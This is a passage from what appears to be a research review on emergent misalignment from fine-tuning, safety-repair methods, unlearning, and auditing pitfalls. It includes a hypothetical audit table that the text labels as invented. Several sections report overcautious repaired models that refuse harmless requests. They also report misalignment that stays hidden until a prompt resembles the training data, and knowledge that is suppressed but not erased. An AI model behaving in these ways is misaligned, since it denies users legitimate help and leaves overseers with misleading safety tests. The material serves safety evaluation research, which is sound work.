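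Drake and Eberstadt found much less similarity. They compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in models trained on four datasets, after correcting for activations varying more in some directions than in others. Similarities between datasets ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. Repeated runs on the same insecure code gave 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates doesn't explain the low values. Much of the reason is the correction, which reduced the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

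The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since one compares the overall shift caused by fine-tuning and the other compares the difference between bad and good answers. Drake and Eberstadt also have causal evidence that the directions are not interchangeable. Removing a medical model's own direction from its activations cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead did not help.

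These similarities all concern activations, but other evidence concerns the weights or the parts of the network that contain them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies weights from one kind of harmful fine-tuning and removes them before a new fine-tune. This often reduced the misalignment caused by a different kind of harmful data and mostly preserved general ability. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads by their contribution in three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and three of the top five locations were the same in all three. Shared locations make a shared weight direction more plausible, but two fine-tunes can change the same weights in different directions.

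A direction in the activations does not translate easily into a weight edit. When Nadaf removed a misalignment subspace from the activations throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 to 0.0 percent, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5 percent. The model also stopped learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect. Subtracting the corresponding part of the weight change after training didn't reduce misalignment either, which is unsurprising because that part made up only 0.3 percent of the change.

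Nadaf also built a weight subspace from the three models' updates. A fine-tune's update was roughly a hundred times as concentrated in this subspace as expected by chance, but Nadaf did not try removing the subspace after training. These failures are therefore not evidence against contrastive weight steering, which takes its direction from the weight changes and uses the whole direction.

### Limits of behaviour directions

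An engineer has to name a behaviour before training a pair of models on it. In the running example, someone who expects weaker refusals can build a refusal direction, but that direction may not show that the model has also become more sycophantic. Fierro and Roger warn that because their training data consists of simple answers in which a model deliberately displays a trait, the direction may capture only misalignment that people can recognise. Subtler forms could remain after the edit. A weight direction would also miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning during a task, if training had not reinforced a misaligned character.

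A weight change's cosine with a known direction is only a rough guide to behaviour. *TensorMutation* (2026) predicts the weight changes that deliberate training faults would cause in neural networks. Predictions closer to the true direction tended to reproduce the faulty behaviour better, but the median rank correlations were only 0.34 and 0.24 for its two versions. Models with better predicted directions overall did not consistently behave more like the faulty ones.

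Pushing against a bad direction during training can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt used activation steering to push models away from the misalignment direction while training all their weights on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19 to 28 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. Random directions of the same size caused no increase. Contrastive weight steering changes the model after training, so the optimiser can't compensate for the edit at the time, though it could during later fine-tuning.

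Finally, the arithmetic needs a common base model, because adding two vectors makes sense only if each entry refers to the same weight in the same role. Ilharco and colleagues combined only models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. An engineer who moves to a new release of the base model would therefore normally have to train a new pair of fine-tunes for every behaviour direction. Ilharco and colleagues also found that high learning rates harmed combined models more than individual ones.

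## Checking behaviour after an edit, and how the checks mislead

An engineer can use signs, sizes, projections or whole directions to choose an edit, but has to run the edited model to find out whether it refuses harmful requests. The result also depends on how the engineer tests, since researchers auditing fine-tuned and edited models got different results for the same model when they changed the prompt format, the benchmark or the judge.

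### The same prompts in different templates

A chat model usually receives a request inside a template, fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and where the answer should start. Zhu and colleagues tested how the template affects their interaction ratio, which measures how far the effects of two merged task vectors fail to add up. They used 60 public programming prompts and two merged models, one combining code with safety and the other code with mathematics. The table shows how many percentage points higher the ratio was for code with safety than for code with mathematics.

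| Format of the 60 prompts | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca template, used in training the adapters | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML, a chat template not used in training them | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The training template almost eliminated the difference. The researchers had predicted that ChatML would do the same, but the difference remained large. Running the programs the models wrote did not reliably reveal the difference either.

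In the companion study, Zhu traces the effect to the ratio's denominator, which measures how far the merged model's predictions have moved from the base model's. The training template tells the model to do what the adapters taught it, so the predictions move much further. The denominator rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction did not shrink. An interaction of 0.002 would therefore fall from 8 percent of the denominator to 0.6 percent. Two other instruction templates also inflated the denominator, by a factor of 11 to 35, but a prefix of the same length without an instruction did not hide the interaction. With six task vectors instead of two, the ratio under the training template rose from 0.003 to 0.82, so the template doesn't always make interference look small.

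A team that tests only in its own template could therefore report that two updates hardly interact when they interact as much as before. Erasing the interaction did not repair Zhu's collapsed merges, so this doesn't mean that the template hides a broken model. The ratio is a poor measure of damage in any format. In the smaller model, TIES-Merging had the highest measured interference of four methods but preserved behaviour best, though this did not happen in the larger model.

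Zhu and colleagues recommend using raw prompts of the kinds users will send, comparing the merge with a second merge of matched size, and running ordinary benchmarks before deployment. Neither study tested refusals.

### Misbehaviour near the training data

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Conditional misalignment* that safety can depend on the prompt format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to eight general questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was 22.3 percent for a model whose training data was 20 percent insecure code.

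They also tried to repair a model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model passed the standard test, but 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The repair removed most of the problem, but the rest would be easy to miss. At a rate of 0.41 percent, a sample of 100 answers would contain no misaligned ones about two-thirds of the time. An auditor would need about 730 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

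GSM8K contains no harmful answers, so the mathematics model has no exact counterpart to the insecure code. The closest test is a harmful request phrased as a word problem, as in Fierro and Roger's refusal experiment.

### A loss of ability that looks like a loss of safety

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety score makes sense only alongside a measure of the model's capability. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings and five epochs each, then tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, classified the answers as harmful or not, and a second judge checked whether the models had complied. The researchers also measured task accuracy and used perplexity to find incoherent answers.

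Training Qwen3-4B on ARC, a dataset of science questions answered with a single letter, raised its accuracy from 78.2 to 86.9 percent. But the share of its answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe also rose, from 27.0 to 48.7 percent. Many models trained on such short answers had started to answer harmful requests with a single letter or word too. Llama Guard flagged many of these answers, even though a reply of "C" helps nobody do harm. At least part of the apparent loss of safety was therefore a loss of the ability to write a normal answer. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since a judge that treats meaningless answers as safe would approve a repair that left the model unable to answer normally.

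Models trained on GSM8K learn to write full solutions, which makes this problem less likely, but the choice of benchmark still mattered. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B gave clearly fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of requests from BeaverTails. The time of testing also mattered, because across models and tasks, harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common again.

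The researchers also tested Safe LoRA, the projection method of Hsu and colleagues. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, then the share of harmful answers, both in percent. For Safe LoRA, the researchers trained 20 versions of each model, and the table shows the most accurate and the safest.

| Model | Original | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
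| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the safest version lost 83 percent of the improvement in mathematics, while the most accurate one lost 3 percent and was almost as safe. This supports the idea that Safe LoRA's published results conflict because the settings differed. The selected figures are slightly too good, because the best of 20 versions usually scores well partly by luck. Qwen3-4B needed no safety repair, because mathematics training alone had made it much safer by this measure.

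### Repair methods in one library

Most repair methods come with their own fine-tuned models, judges and baselines, so their published results are hard to compare. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a library that implements many of these methods and tests them in the same way. They fine-tuned four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data, giving 16 combinations of model and data, and measured the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over seven benchmarks.

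The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Mathematics lowered it by 0 to 5.6 points, general instructions by 26 to 44 points, and code by anywhere from 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B to 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

The next table compares three kinds of repair by the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector to the finished model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the finished model against harmful answers. The third repair, which the researchers label SafeGrad/Vaccine, repeats the fine-tuning with a defence.

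| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad/Vaccine | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Task arithmetic did best after the mild damage from mathematics, while the slower methods did better after heavier damage. Seth and colleagues don't treat this as a general ranking, because the methods need different data and start from different models. SafeGrad/Vaccine also has an advantage because it restarts from the undamaged original model.

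Nine of the 12 repaired models refused more harmful requests than the original did, so the repairs may have made them too cautious. The library has a test for this, with 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming, but the researchers don't report its results alongside these figures.

Seven other published defences (LookAhead, TAR, LISA, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP) barely beat ordinary fine-tuning. They also failed to carry over between model families, with refusal rates of at most 22 percent. This is a reason for caution about published gains, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong, because several of these methods were designed for harmful training data. Seth and colleagues used one harmless training recipe, their own implementations and a single run per result.

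SafeGrad/Vaccine raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy by 8.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA did about as well. SCRUB, an unlearning method, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero, which a test of refusals alone would not have revealed. The strength of an edit also matters. In a Llama-3.2-3B model trained on medical consultations, a safety vector meant to raise the refusal rate on the HarmBench collection lowered it from 57.5 to 13.5 percent when applied at full strength. At a fifth of that strength, the refusal rate rose to 72.0 percent.

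The benchmarks sometimes gave very different results for the same model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on medical data refused 79.5 percent of requests from HarmBench and 22.1 percent of those from AdvBench. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were judged. A trained model judged the HarmBench answers, while the AdvBench test only checked whether an answer began with a standard refusal phrase, so it would miss a refusal worded differently.

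General benchmarks can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assess loan applications. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent, and a weight repair raised it to 93.5 percent, above the original. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, fine-tuning raised the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion as a justification from 66.7 to 95.8 percent, and the repair lowered it only to 91.7 percent. These three shares are multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had 24 prompts and the repair changed the result on just one.

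### Deleted or only hidden

An edited model can pass every test of its answers and still contain what the edit was meant to remove. Research on unlearning has examined this problem most closely. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose use of the term, defines unlearning as making a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data, even if the model loses useful abilities. By this definition, the engineer's edit does not count as unlearning, because it is meant to keep the mathematics the model learned from the same data that caused the loss of refusals.

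Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether forgotten material comes back after brief retraining. They applied 100 forgetting requests to the language model Yi-6B by raising its loss on the data to be forgotten. The table shows percentage accuracy on that data, then on other data, for two learning rates.

| Stage | Lower learning rate | Six times higher |
|---|---|---|
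| Original | 78.9 / 65.5 | 78.9 / 65.5 |
| After unlearning | 9.1 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| After retraining on the forgotten data | 80.0 / 65.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 |

Both models seemed ruined after unlearning, but only the first recovered fully. This difference was not visible beforehand from accuracy alone, but it was visible in the models' internal signals, which had moved on average more than ten times as far in the second model. Milder unlearning usually caused a modest loss of accuracy that retraining reversed.

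Retraining on the forgotten data could teach it again, so a fair test compares how fast an unlearned model recovers the data with how fast another model learns it for the first time. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) made this comparison in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. After one pass over the data, unlearned models reproduced the answers far better than a model seeing them for the first time, which is good evidence that much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

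Xu and colleagues found a case of forgetting that seemed targeted and lasting. Accuracy on the data to forget fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and recovered only to 31.5 percent after retraining. But the retraining used unrelated data, which is a weaker test, and accuracy on other data also fell by 14 points. Lasting removal without other damage may be possible, but current methods rarely achieve it.

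Lee, Kim and Jo also measured what remains inside a model without retraining it. They copied internal signals from the unlearned model into the original model while it processed the same question. If the original can still produce the answer, those signals still contain the knowledge. For each layer, they calculated

erasure = (drop in the answer's log-probability with the unlearned model's signals) / (drop with signals from a model that never saw the data),

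limited to values between 0 and 1. They then averaged over the layers that hold the knowledge, giving more weight to layers with a larger drop in the denominator. One model had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about the data to forget. Its average erasure was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind, including names and book titles. Most of the knowledge was still there, and the model had only learned not to express it.

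They also compared 20 measures by how well each distinguished models trained with the data from models trained without it. Their own measure ranked such pairs correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a measure based on Fisher information and 50 percent for chance. Fisher information is therefore a poor way to check an edit, even if it helped to choose the weights.

Refusals that disappear during fine-tuning also seem to survive in a hidden form. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples fully restored refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Adding a fixed piece of text before the answer, with no change to the weights, lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. These results are encouraging for repair, but if such small interventions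 can bring refusals back, many edits might do so without targeting the weights that caused the loss. A successful repair is therefore weaker evidence for the rule used to choose the edit.

### An audit of the mathematics model

Suppose an engineer has used a combined sign-and-importance rule to edit the model trained on GSM8K, and wants to know whether to deploy it. The engineer should compare four models: the original chat model, the fine-tuned model, the repaired model, and a norm-matched control with randomly chosen deletions. A single random edit could be unusually good or bad, so the engineer should average the control results over several. All settings, such as the share of entries to delete, should be chosen using examples that are not in the audit.

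The audit needs new word problems to test the wanted skill and harmful requests from several benchmarks to test safety. The harmful requests should be run with and without the chat template, and some should be phrased as word problems. The model should write complete answers itself, because an answer can begin with a refusal and then comply. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also reports that many tests of edited facts feed the model the correct words as it goes, which keeps early mistakes from affecting later words and makes the edits look more successful than they are. Two judges should rate the answers, and the engineer should read a sample, especially where the judges disagree or the text is incoherent.

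The audit also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that tests of edited facts usually lack such negative examples, so edits that rely on shortcuts can pass. A repaired model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" would pass a test with only harmful requests.

Finally, the engineer should fine-tune all four models a little further on the same harmless data and test them again. *SPQR* (2025) uses this kind of test for image generators because ordinary users fine-tune models without meaning harm. General instruction data is a good choice because it weakened refusals far more than mathematics data did in SafeTune's tests. Seth and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive repeated fine-tuning.

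The figures in the next table are invented to show how to read such an audit. All are percentages.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word problems solved | 30 | 43 | 42 | 40 |
| Harmful requests refused, chat template | 98 | 80 | 97 | 92 |
| Harmful requests refused, no template | 95 | 70 | 88 | 85 |
| Harmful requests refused, phrased as word problems | 90 | 45 | 60 | 58 |
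| Harmless requests refused | 8 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| Harmful requests refused after further fine-tuning, chat template | 80 | 50 | 62 | 60 |

In the first two rows, the repair keeps 12 of the 13 points gained in mathematics and restores 17 of the 18 points lost in refusals. But the random control restores 12 of those 18 points, so the rule accounts for only about five. On requests phrased as word problems, the repair recovers a third of the loss and beats the control by two points. With 500 requests, the standard error of that difference is about three points, so the rule may have contributed nothing there.

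The repaired model also refuses twice as many harmless requests as the original, while the control does not. The rule's small advantage on harmful requests could therefore come from a general reluctance to answer. After further fine-tuning, the refusal rate drops by 35 points for the repaired model and 18 for the original. The repaired model's lead over the control shrinks to two points.

Given these results, the engineer should not deploy the repaired model. It would be better to repeat the fine-tuning with some refusals mixed into the mathematics data, then run the same audit on the new model.
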